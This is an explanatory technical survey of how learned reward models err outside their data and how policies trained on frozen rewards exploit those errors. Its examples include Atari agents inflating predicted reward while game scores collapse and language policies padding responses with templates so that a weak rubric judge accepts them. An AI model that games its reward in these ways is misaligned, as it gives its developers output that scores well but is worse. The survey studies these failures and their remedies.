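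Some of the shared error in language reward models comes from pretraining. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of the language model T5 that differed only in their random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task with nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. When one of these models was used to pick the best of several responses, models from the same pretraining run also scored the pick too high, while models from other pretraining runs scored it significantly lower. But even reward models from different pretraining runs shared some errors, and assistants trained on their combined score overused formulaic answer formats.

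Comparing the networks' scores would not reveal such errors. If all five overrate a state by the same amount, their scores match those that five accurate networks would give a better state. Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone cannot distinguish these cases without outside evidence or further assumptions. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that a growing ensemble approaches the best achievable result at a rate of 1/√n, but only if its members are unbiased.

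### What sequential choice adds

A language reward model usually scores a response once, while a robot's policy can collect a high score at every step. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps, demonstrated states score 1, and the highest-scoring unvisited state scores 1.25. A policy that stays on demonstrated states collects 100. A policy that spends 20 steps reaching the overrated state, scoring 0 on the way, and then stays there also collects 80 × 1.25 = 100. If it gets there in fewer steps, it collects more than the demonstrated behavior, although its true return is 0.

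Staying in one state matters because independent errors mostly cancel when a policy passes through many states. Over 100 different unvisited states, the total error has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √100 = 5, so a total score of 100 would be 20 standard deviations above average. If the policy spends all 100 steps in one state, the same error counts 100 times. The total then has a standard deviation of 0.5 × 100 = 50, so a score of 100 is only two standard deviations above average.

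Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, use the term "reward delusion" for large overestimates on states far from the labeled data. Because neighboring states tend to have similar errors, a policy can move around inside a region of such states and keep collecting the excess score.

A stronger search also reaches more candidates. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) reports that a weaker evaluator picked the wrong response more often as the number of candidates rose from 16 to 64. Afrin and Shihab prove that, apart from a constant offset, the selected candidate's score overstates its true quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, where K is the number of candidates and v bounds the variance of the error. Their bound also holds when the search adapts to earlier scores, as long as the errors of new candidates still average zero given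 what the search has found so far. Policy training can break this condition by moving toward the neighbors of states that scored too high, so the slow growth in the table of unvisited states may understate the errors an optimizer finds.

### The comparison with action values

Much of the evidence for overestimation comes from offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed log of behavior. Many of its methods learn action values. An action value is the total future reward, usually discounted, that a policy can expect after taking a given action in a given state. A common training target for the network is

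target = reward + γ × (highest estimated value among the actions in the next state),

where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. Using the network's own estimates as training targets in this way is called bootstrapping. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) explains that the estimates can be badly wrong when the next action is rare or missing in the log. Taking the highest estimate then applies the optimizer's curse at every update.

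Suppose all true rewards are 0, each state has ten actions, and the value estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest estimate in each state then averages 0.77. If every round of training adds new errors of this size and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the overestimate b levels off at about 76, the solution to b = 0.99 × (b + 0.77). In practice the growth can be worse, and *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows value estimates exploding after many updates.

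A reward network trained on human judgments has no such loop, because overrating one state, such as a broken plate, doesn't raise the label people give any other. If the network is wrong by at most ε in every state, a policy's discounted return is wrong by at most ε/(1 − γ), or 100ε when γ is 0.99. *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) proves an error bound proportional to 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 for the same γ, for action values learned from a log that doesn't accurately reflect how the environment responds.

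Reward errors are harder to correct through experience than value errors. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) points out that an online agent acts on its overestimated values, collects new data and corrects the estimates. But if a frozen reward network overrates a state, visiting that state only produces the same high score again.

A policy trained offline on a learned reward can suffer from both kinds of error. Azad and colleagues are unusual in training the reward itself by bootstrapping. Their targets use the demonstrator's next action instead of the highest-valued one, so errors can spread between states, but no maximum selects the optimistic ones.

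### When the average error is also positive

Demonstrations that contain only successes can bias the average score of unvisited states upward. A network trained only on states labeled 1 can reach zero loss by outputting 1 everywhere, so its optimal constant solution is 1. Drift toward that constant overrates every state that is truly worth 0. In the example with the 100 unvisited states, raising their average score from 0 to 1 would let half of them outscore the demonstrated states without any search. Background samples directly counter this bias only for the states they contain.

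Azad and colleagues found an optimistic bias without optimizing a policy. They added random noise to expert trajectories for a simulated robot hand and scored the results with a reward trained on demonstrations alone. The noisy trajectories scored about as high as the originals, and only modestly lower when the noise was large.

States may also be missing from the data because they are bad. In *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) note that systems such as recommenders tend to avoid low-reward actions while collecting data, to spare their users. A standard method for learning from these logs implicitly gives missing actions a reward of 0, which is cautious when rewards run from 0 to 1. When Sachdeva and colleagues shifted the rewards to run from −1 to 0, the same default became the highest possible reward, and performance dropped sharply.

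In the same experiments, predicting the rewards of missing actions with a regression model tended to work better than giving them all the minimum reward. The advantage shrank when the regression model lacked important inputs.

A model of the wrong shape can also be too optimistic outside its data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the benefit of a treatment rises to a peak and then falls to zero. The fitted model has an arbitrarily small average error on past data, but the treatment it recommends has no benefit. The error lies where data are sparse, as in the example of scrubbing a plate too hard.

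The average bias can also be negative. Generative adversarial imitation learning trains a network to tell expert behavior from the policy's behavior and uses the network's output as the reward. Xu and Denil explain that this training treats everything the policy does as failure, even after the policy has begun to succeed. The network may then tell the policy from the expert by irrelevant details, such as the lighting in camera images, and give the policy low rewards whatever it does.

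## What happens when a new policy is trained on a frozen reward?

People can correct a reward network's optimistic errors during online training because they keep labeling clips of the policy's latest behavior. Researchers usually evaluate the network by the return of this policy, called the sampler. A stricter test is to freeze the finished network and use it to train a second policy, called the relearner, from random weights.

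The sampler, the policy trained alongside the reward network, learns from a sequence of reward functions, each improved by labels on the sampler's mistakes. The relearner, a new policy, trains only on the last network in that sequence, and nobody labels its mistakes. It also starts with random behavior, in states that a skilled sampler no longer visits. The early comparisons usually stay in the training set, so the final network was trained on some poor behavior, but the relearner may behave poorly in other ways.

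Suppose the robot that puts away plates never broke one while people were labeling its behavior. The lookup table still gives 0.69 for the rack, −0.69 for the counter and 0.9 for a broken plate. The policy trained alongside the reward (the sampler) puts nearly every plate in the rack, so its true return is high. A new policy trained on the frozen reward (a relearner) starts with random movements and soon drops and breaks a plate. It receives 0.9, more than the 0.69 for the rack, so it learns to drop plates.

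McKinney and colleagues concede that this may not matter to someone who needs one policy for one environment, since they can keep the sampler and discard the reward. But they argue that such a method has learned a policy, using the reward only as an aid in training it. Anyone who later wants to train a larger network or use a better algorithm needs a reward that can train a new policy.

A relearner that finds a reward delusion scores high on the learned reward and low on the true one. A relearner can also score low on both, because the learned reward gives an untrained policy no useful signal. Both failures show that the learned reward extrapolates badly, but only the delusion shows an optimizer exploiting states whose reward the network overestimates.

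### Labels from the start of training only

Christiano and colleagues ran an early version of the experiment in 2017, while testing which parts of their method mattered. In one variant, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, then kept training the policy without new ones. A program labeled the comparisons by checking which clip had the higher true reward. They used 700 labels and five runs for each robot task, and 5,500 labels and three runs for each Atari game.

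The resulting policies did poorly and sometimes behaved strangely. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. Christiano and colleagues explain that the states a policy visits change as it learns, so the early comparisons captured only part of the true reward. Early in training, a Pong policy loses many points and wins few, which may be why the reward captured losses better than wins.

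This experiment is not quite a relearning test, because the labels came from unskilled play and the policy moved away from the labeled states as it improved. A new policy trained on a frozen reward has the reverse problem if most of the labels came from skilled play, since it starts unskilled and few of the labels cover the states it visits first.

### Frozen rewards in Atari games

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained a reward network and a sampler together in nine games, using human demonstrations and 6,800 comparisons of 1.7-second clips. A program again labelled the comparisons from the game's score. The researchers then froze the reward network from the best run of each game and trained a new policy on it for 50 million steps.

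The new policy did not do significantly better than the samplers in any game, even though a finished reward ought to make learning easier because the policy doesn't have to wait for the reward to improve. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the samplers had averaged about 35,000, 3,000 and 52,000 points respectively.

In all three games the predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed, so the new policies had found flaws in the learned reward to exploit. Ibarz and colleagues show these curves for one run per game. Leike and colleagues cited these early experiments in 2018 when they warned about frozen rewards, and reprinted the figure.

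Persistent exploitation appeared only when the reward was frozen. During online training, the game score sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors. Online training also holds the reward fixed, but refits it to new labels every 100,000 steps. The frozen reward went through 500 times as much optimization without a correction.

Some of these failures may not involve off-data states. The learned rewards matched the true score closely over 1,000 steps but less closely over 25, and Ibarz and colleagues suggest that policies exploited rewards that came at slightly the wrong time. The comparison loss allows such errors because it depends only on the sum of the predicted rewards over each clip. If a clip shows a player walking to a door and opening it, the network can reward the walk instead of the opening and still predict the label correctly.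 Only clips of players who walk to the door without opening it would expose the mistake. Without such clips, a policy could collect reward by repeatedly walking up to the door, while staying in states similar to those in the training data.

### More practice for the sampler, less for the relearner to learn from

McKinney and colleagues studied what makes relearning fail. Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for effort. They collected 2,000 comparisons, spread evenly over 50 rounds, and varied how long the sampler trained between rounds, for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five relearners on each finished reward, which gave 50 relearners per setting.

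More training raised the sampler's true return but lowered that of the relearners, the new policies trained on the frozen reward. An engineer who judged settings only by the samplers' return would have chosen the one whose learned rewards were worst for training new policies.

McKinney and colleagues suspect that the mix of comparisons is responsible. In an example dataset from the 8-million-step setting, nearly all the clips showed high-reward running, while one from the 1-million-step setting covered the range from bad to good more evenly. They hypothesize that a reward network trained on few clips of the transition from bad to good running overfits to good running, so its rewards are a poor guide for a randomly initialized policy.

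The mix of comparisons could shift with the total number of training steps. Each round adds 40 comparisons. Suppose a sampler needs 400,000 steps to learn to run well. With 1 million steps in total, it trains for 20,000 steps per round and needs 20 rounds, so about 800 comparisons are collected while it is still learning. With 8 million steps, it trains for 160,000 steps per round and runs well by the third round, so about 100 comparisons are collected while it is still learning.

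The hypothesis fits the results, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. A direct test would add clips of bad running to the 8-million-step dataset and check whether the relearners recover. The published learning curves also show only true returns, so readers can't tell whether the HalfCheetah relearners had found delusions or simply failed to learn.

In a 10-by-10 grid world where the policy had to walk from one corner to another, more sampler training did not hurt the relearners, and they did slightly better than their samplers. This was true even though the learned reward got worse after 400,000 steps, according to a distance measure that ignores differences of scale and potential shaping.

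McKinney and colleagues suggest that this happens because the grid is easy. The sampler either finds the best policy for the current reward in every round, in which case a relearner can only match it, or explores too little, in which case reward learning fails altogether. Unlike in HalfCheetah, they also computed the relearner's policy directly from the reward, so it never went through a phase of poor performance in which misleading rewards could hold it back.

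### Delusions in the unvisited room

The delusions became visible in a second grid world, which had 20 by 20 cells and two rooms joined by a gap two cells wide. The policy earned reward for staying in the inside room. The samplers learned to stay there, so few comparisons came from the outside room.

The reward network had a separate input for every cell. If no compared clip entered a cell, the weights attached to that cell's input received no gradient and kept their random starting values. The trained later layers then computed the cell's score from those values. Some of these scores were higher than any in the inside room. With a single reward network, some relearners did substantially better than their samplers, but almost as many did substantially worse, with returns close to zero.

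McKinney and colleagues then averaged five networks, each trained on a different resampling of the comparisons. Over 20 seeds, all the relearners now did at least as well as their samplers. The ensemble hardly affected the samplers, so the usual evaluation would have shown almost no difference between the two designs.

Averaging the networks' scores worked because it lowered the highest scores in the outside room. Each network started from different random weights, so their errors in unvisited cells were unlikely to match. Language reward models built from the same pretrained model are more likely to share errors.

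McKinney and colleagues say that their true rewards are simple, and that HalfCheetah's is nearly linear in the network's inputs. They don't know whether the Atari failures have the same cause. They also warn that ensembles and shorter sampler training, which helped in their small experiments, may not help at larger scale.

### When relearning works

Relearners sometimes match or beat their samplers. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) reports the same test on two simulated walking robots, with a standard reward network and a dynamics-aware one, which is designed to reflect how the environment responds to actions. On the two-legged walker, relearners usually did slightly worse than samplers, which suggests some overfitting to the sampler's behavior. On the four-legged robot, relearners with the dynamics-aware reward beat their samplers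 at some amounts of feedback. With the standard reward, they did worse, equally well or better, depending on the amount of feedback.

A relearner may outperform the sampler because it trains on the finished reward from its first step. The sampler trains at first on rewards fitted to very few labels, and may pick up habits that are hard to unlearn.

### Language models start on familiar ground

Developers commonly train language models on a frozen reward model, but the policy starts differently from a robot relearner. It often starts as the same model that produced the responses compared in the reward model's training data. Its first responses therefore resemble that data, and its later ones move away from it as the policy learns, as happened with the policies that Christiano and colleagues trained on early labels.

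Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured the results for small models on two tasks, summarizing posts and following general instructions. A stronger model, instead of people, compared pairs of responses. A reward network learned from these comparisons, and a policy then trained on the frozen network. The table shows how often the stronger model preferred the policy's response to a human-written one. The last column is for an ensemble of three reward networks that lowers the reward where they disagree.

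| Task and policy | Before training | One reward network | Three reward networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% |

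Training on a single frozen reward network improved all four summarization policies, three of them by a wide margin, but made both instruction-following policies worse. Even on summaries, the network's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell toward chance (50%) as the policy moved away from its starting point.

The ensemble succeeded in the two-room grid, but it did worse than a single network on every summarization policy and left the instruction policies about where they had started. Ono and colleagues used smaller networks in the ensemble to keep the total size comparable, which may explain part of the gap. But larger networks did not solve the problem for the Pythia 1B ensemble. Several of the ensemble results come from a single run.

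A reward model can also be a language model that reads two responses and picks the better one. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained such judges on pairs of short stories labeled by a larger reference judge, which was itself trained on Reddit votes. In one run, where the policy and its judge had 4 billion parameters each, the reference judge's rating of the policy peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460.

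A policy trained with an off-the-shelf version of the same judge ended slightly higher, at 542. That judge agreed with the reference on only about 60% of held-out pairs, compared with more than 80% for the trained judge. The trained judge's policy reached a higher peak, so training the judge did help for a while, but held-out accuracy did not predict which policy would be better at the end. Raychev and colleagues caution that the reference is also a learned model, and that its preferences may become unreliable on the policy's later stories.

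### Rubrics graded by a judge

Many developers now replace the single learned score with a rubric, a list of written criteria for each prompt. A language model judges whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is

R = (total weight of the criteria judged satisfied) / (total weight of all criteria).

If three criteria have weights 5, 3 and 2 and the judge accepts the first and last, the reward is 0.7.

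A rubric specifies in advance what earns reward, while a reward network fitted to comparisons has to infer it from examples. The rubric's reward cannot exceed 1, so a bad response can at most tie with a perfect one. The judge is usually a general-purpose model that wasn't fitted to comparisons for the task, so there is no reward dataset for judging whether a response is familiar. Errors arise when the judge marks a criterion as met when it isn't, or when the rubric omits something important. Rubric experiments can therefore show what optimization does to a frozen score, but they are less informative about how a network extrapolates from labeled states.

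In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B on medical and science rubrics, with the inexpensive model GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the policy's responses on separate benchmarks. On the medical benchmark, both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. On the science benchmark, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

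Late in training, the policy had learned to write templates, which consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. Every late response on science ran to the length limit. At step 600, the training judge accepted and the stronger judge rejected 41.5% of all medical criteria, while the reverse happened for only 2.5%.

GPT-4o mini's errors are much less one-sided on responses that were not optimized for it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared its judgments with those of a panel of three leading models on medical responses from an untrained policy. GPT-4o mini wrongly accepted 10.3% of the criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%. The comparison between the two studies is rough because their prompts, policies and reference judges differ. Still, the difference in errors is what one would expect if training selects responses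 that the judge overrates.

Most of Yang and colleagues' results come from single runs, and the stronger judge can also be wrong. A constant bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the other rises, but a bias that changes with the policy's style could. Changing the reward during training reduced the damage. When they scored a random half of each rubric's criteria at every step, the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 was 57.4% in science and 30.1% in medicine, compared with 50.4% and 28.2% without this change. The scores still declined from their peaks.

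A stronger judge made more difference. Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same policy with GPT-4o mini as the judge and with GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with their panel on about 92% of criteria before training. Of the criteria each judge newly accepted, they measured the share that the whole panel rejected. With GPT-4o mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%, and the training score closely tracked the panel's.

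Accurate grading could not make up for what the rubrics left out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the policy trained using a stronger judge. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the original. Training had made the responses more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

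## When do wrong scores on unvisited states change behavior?

In McKinney and colleagues' two-room grid, the arbitrary scores of unvisited cells caused some new policies to behave wrongly but not others. An arbitrary score does harm only if it changes which behavior the optimizer selects, so a reward can be wrong over most of the state space and still produce the right policy.

### Potential shaping

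Some changes to a reward leave the best policy alone in every environment. Choose any bounded function Φ, called a potential, that gives each state a number. Potential shaping changes the reward R for moving from state s to state s′ with action a into

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Over a trajectory through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted sum of the added terms is

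[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Every potential except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The first potential depends only on the starting state, which the policy doesn't choose, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

The individual rewards can change a great deal. Suppose Φ is 100 whenever the robot is holding a plate and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.99. Picking up a plate then adds 99 to the reward, each step of holding it subtracts 1, and putting it down subtracts 100. If the robot holds the plate for one step before putting it down, the discounted sum of these changes is 99 − 0.99 − 98.01 = 0. A network with these errors would look badly wrong at almost every step, but it would train the same policy.

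Adding a constant to every reward is a special case, in which Φ is the same everywhere. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is also harmless. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) cites a 1999 theorem that any other additive change makes an entirely different set of policies optimal for some reward in some environment.

The errors cancel only over a long trajectory. If an episode stops after T steps, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains, and the policy can influence it by choosing where to finish. A language reward model scores each response once, so no later step can cancel an error. The only additive errors that are always harmless in this setting are those that depend on the prompt alone.

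Errors that amount to potential shaping don't change which behavior is optimal, but random extrapolation errors will rarely take that form. If a network scores only the state the robot arrives in, its errors must be the same for every state to amount to potential shaping in all environments. An error such as scoring a broken plate 0.9 is therefore unlikely to be harmless for this reason.

### States the policy doesn't reach

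If the plates are steel, the score of 0.9 for a broken plate has no effect, because the robot never receives it. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) restate a theorem that covers such cases when the environment is known. Two reward functions rank all policies identically exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, positive scaling, and changes that preserve the expected reward of every action in every state. Because the last kind of change is allowed, a network can give any score to a transition that never happens without affecting the ranking.

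A policy may also be able to reach a state but almost never do so during training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze this for language models trained by policy gradient, the standard method, which adjusts the model's weights to raise its average score. In the simplest version of their model, the push toward a response is

(probability of the response) × (its score − the policy's average score).

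Suppose a nonsensical response has a one-in-a-million probability and scores 1 above average, while a decent response has a 10% probability and scores 0.2 above average. The push toward the decent response is 20,000 times as strong. Responses that score below the policy's starting average generally don't gain probability either, so most errors in their scores are also harmless.

The theorem for improbable responses holds only for a limited training time. It guarantees that the trained policy stays close to the one the true reward would produce, provided that the misjudged responses start with a total probability below a threshold. That threshold shrinks exponentially with training time. With feature vectors of length 1, each extra unit of time divides it by about 22,000. The analysis also assumes a single prompt and a simplified policy. It is compatible with the medical rubric experiment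 of Yang and colleagues, in which the policy improved before it declined.

### Errors that keep the right order

Suppose people would rank the rack first, the counter second and a broken plate last. If the broken plate's score in the lookup table had started at 0.3 instead of 0.9, the final scores would be 0.69 for the rack, 0.3 for the broken plate and −0.69 for the counter. The robot would still put every plate in the rack while there was room, but once the rack was full, it would break plates instead of putting them on the counter. Gleave and colleagues use an abstract version of this example to argue that watching a trained policy can make a bad reward look good.

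A reward network can rank states correctly and still lead a robot to the wrong choice. Suppose three states have true rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1, and the robot can either reach the middle state for certain or take an even chance of reaching the worst or the best. The certain option is better, since the gamble averages 0.5. A network that outputs 0, 0.4 and 1 ranks the states correctly, but it scores the certain option at 0.4, below the gamble's 0.5.

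Gleave and colleagues give a similar case in a three-by-three grid. Two rewards have the same optimal policy as long as every move succeeds. When the agent sometimes slips, only one of them makes it worth accepting a penalty of 1 to stay away from a cliff with a penalty of 4. Errors that were harmless in the training environment can therefore matter if the environment later responds differently to the agent's actions.

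Skalse and colleagues also cite a result that two rewards will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Almost any learned reward will therefore rank some pair in the wrong order, and the damage depends on whether training moves the policy from the better one to the worse one.

A wrong score can even help training. Shang and colleagues simulated a policy choosing among responses, where the best had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the rest −1. When the mediocre response was initially much more likely than the best one, training on the true reward made the policy favor the mediocre response, and it stalled there. When the mediocre response was wrongly scored −1, the policy moved directly to the best one. The reverse error, giving a bad response a middling score, can slow training even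 though that response never has the highest score.

Shang and colleagues then tested whether this helps predict which reward models work. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each and used another reward model as the true reward. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted improvement poorly. A version that ignored mistakes among responses scoring below the policy's average usually did better, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to improbable responses did not consistently help, so errors on those responses were probably not the main reason accuracy predicts poorly.

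### The wrong rule and the right policy

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) found a reward network that had learned the wrong rule but still trained good policies. In their grid, a goal appeared at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The true reward was 1 when the agent covered the goal and 0 otherwise. They trained the network on true rewards along an expert's routes, which should match the true reward more closely than learning from human judgments. The network's inputs were two 11-by-11-pixel images, from before and after each move.

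The environment's own code finds the goals in the first image and checks whether the agent covers one in the second. The gradient of the network's output with respect to the pixels was far larger for the second image than for the first, so Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned to output 0 if a goal was visible after the move and 1 if none was. Both rules fit the training data, because an agent standing on the only goal hides it. The researchers made some transitions by hand to tell the two rules apart.

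| Situation after the move | True reward | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal exists | 0 | about 1 |
| Agent covers one of two goals | 1 | about 0 |
| Agent covers one of many goals | 1 | negative |

They then trained policies in a version of the grid with a goal in each corner. The reward network now output about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative values otherwise. Policies trained on these outputs still earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward. The agent covered a goal when it reached it, which left one fewer visible, so reaching a goal still scored higher than anything else the agent could do.

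Michaud and colleagues also describe an object that would remove every goal from the grid when touched. This network would then output about 1, so a policy trained on its output would head for the object and earn a true return of 0.

The network's error is about 1 in both cases, so a measure of average error would treat them alike. With two goals, the network scores success 1 too low, but still above failure. With the goals destroyed, it scores failure 1 too high, which puts failure above success. Michaud and colleagues saw a looser version of the same robustness in the Atari game Seaquest. They conclude that existing tools for inspecting networks flag many changes in output that don't affect a policy.

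### Small average error, large loss

A reward network can also have a tiny average error on its data and still produce a bad policy. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove this in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, under conditions that otherwise favor the learner. Each decision is a single step, like choosing a response to a prompt. The true reward is a weighted sum of known features with bounded weights, and people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The learner fits the weights by minimizing the usual comparison loss.

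The average squared error in the predicted score differences over the compared pairs shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. But Zhu and colleagues show that in one problem with only four actions, always choosing the highest-scoring action loses at least 0.1 of true reward on average for every n above 1.

The plate example shows how this can happen. Suppose the true rewards are 1 for the rack, 0 for the counter and −1 for a broken plate, and the learned scores must lie between −2 and 2. People compare the rack with the counter 9,999 times and with a broken plate once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the person picks the broken plate in that comparison with probability 1/(1 + e²), or about 12%. If that happens, minimizing the loss raises the broken plate's score to the top of the range, about 3 above the rack's, when it should be 2 below.

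This error of 5 adds only 25/10,000 = 0.0025 to the average squared error. But the policy now breaks every plate and loses 2 each time, so its expected loss is at least 0.12 × 2 = 0.24. A million more comparisons of rack and counter would reduce the average error further without changing that loss.

The data limit the effect of such errors only if they cover the options the policy chooses. If the policy chooses each option at most K times as often as it appears in the data, the average error in the scores of its chosen options is at most K times the average error on the data. A policy that always picks an option making up one ten-thousandth of the data has a K of 10,000. If the option is missing from the data, K is infinite and the bound does not limit the loss. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) notes that its own guarantees for learned rewards fail in the same way.

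Zhu and colleagues prove that a pessimistic learner avoids the failure. It scores each action by the lowest reward consistent with the data, within a margin for sampling error, and its loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n if the data cover the best action well. In the plate example, subtracting 4/√(number of comparisons) would lower the broken plate's score by 4 and the rack's by only 0.04, so the rack would again have the highest score. They concede that their algorithm may not be directly usable with neural networks, and suggest penalizing a language model for moving away from its original behavior, a common practice that has a similar effect.

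Zhu and colleagues' theorem is compatible with the harmless errors that Shang and colleagues describe, because the two papers study different policies. Zhu and colleagues consider a policy that always takes the highest-scoring action, however rare it was in the data. Shang and colleagues consider one that starts from given probabilities and trains for a limited time, so it may never reach the worst errors.

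### Good behavior from wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on fixed logs after setting every reward to zero, replacing the rewards with random numbers between 0 and 1, or reversing the sign of the true rewards. They trained about 16,000 policies with five algorithms on simulated walking and object-handling tasks, including Hopper, in which a one-legged robot should move forward as fast as possible without falling. With a pessimistic algorithm called ATAC, the altered rewards often produced better policies than copying the logged behavior did, and in a few cases better ones than the true rewards did.

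Li and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm and the data together. Many offline algorithms are pessimistic, meaning they penalize actions that lead to states outside the log. With enough pessimism, the policy maximizes the reward it is given only among behaviors that keep it within the log for a long time. In Hopper, the recording stops when the robot falls, so a policy that avoids unfamiliar states also keeps the robot upright.

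Suppose every logged reward is 0, leaving the logged data carries a penalty of 100, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Falling after 50 steps then has a discounted penalty of about 61, while leaving the data after 1,000 steps has one of about 0.004. The policy therefore learns to stay up even though the logged rewards don't penalize falling. If the rewards have the wrong sign, the penalty must also outweigh whatever the policy could gain by falling early, so the algorithm has to be sufficiently pessimistic.

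A robot can stay upright without moving forward. But if the log contains long runs of hopping and none of standing still, the robot can stay within the logged states only by hopping. The data then produce the forward motion that people normally expect the reward to produce.

When Li and colleagues used data without this bias, the effect mostly disappeared. Every recording of HalfCheetah, a running robot, lasts 1,000 steps whether it runs well or badly. In most cases, policies trained on these recordings with wrong rewards did about as well as copying the recorded behavior, or worse. On Hopper and Walker2d recordings that mixed many kinds of behavior, policies trained with wrong rewards generally did worse than those trained with the true reward, because a policy could stay within the data in several ways and only some of them were good. More varied data can therefore make a policy depend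 more on the accuracy of its reward. Li and colleagues also warn that data can be biased toward bad behavior, in which case even the right reward may fail.

These experiments involve no reward network, but their results also apply when one is used to label a fixed log. The algorithm uses the network's scores only for the logged transitions, so a delusion outside the log cannot directly attract the policy. The experiments also weaken a common kind of evidence for a learned reward, that it trained a good offline policy, because the pessimism and the data may explain the policy's performance. Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a control, and a researcher could do the same before attributing a policy's success to a reward network.

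### Measuring only the errors that matter

Comparing the values of two rewards can mislead about whether they rank policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues point out that if a reward and its negative are both multiplied by a tiny constant, the results are almost equal everywhere but rank policies in reverse order. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 changes its values greatly without changing how it ranks policies.

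Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores potential shaping and scale. It first converts each reward to a standard form,

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S and S′ are independently drawn states and A is a randomly drawn action. If shaping raises the potential of s by 1, the first term falls by 1 and −R(s, A, S′) rises by 1, so the standard form stays the same. The other terms cancel the potential of s′ and any constant shift. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, and

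distance = √((1 − ρ)/2).

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on learned rewards for a maze where the agent must get around a wall. EPIC distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite rewards. The distances below use transitions from random behavior. Returns closer to zero are better. The last column applies only to adversarial methods, which train a policy alongside the reward.

| Source of the reward | EPIC distance from true reward | True return of new policy | True return of policy trained alongside |
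|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | under 0.001 | −5.2 | |
| Regression on true rewards | 0.036 | −5.5 | |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | −5.6 | |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.572 | −27.3 | −5.4 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.776 | −30.7 | −5.1 |

The two adversarial rewards show the same gap between sampler and relearner. The policies trained alongside these rewards did well, but new policies trained on them failed. EPIC predicted this failure without training any policy.

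EPIC has trouble with learned rewards because it pairs states at random, which produces transitions that cannot happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A network's score for such a move is arbitrary and affects no policy, but it counts toward the EPIC distance. The paper's alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of the environment to draw plausible next states.

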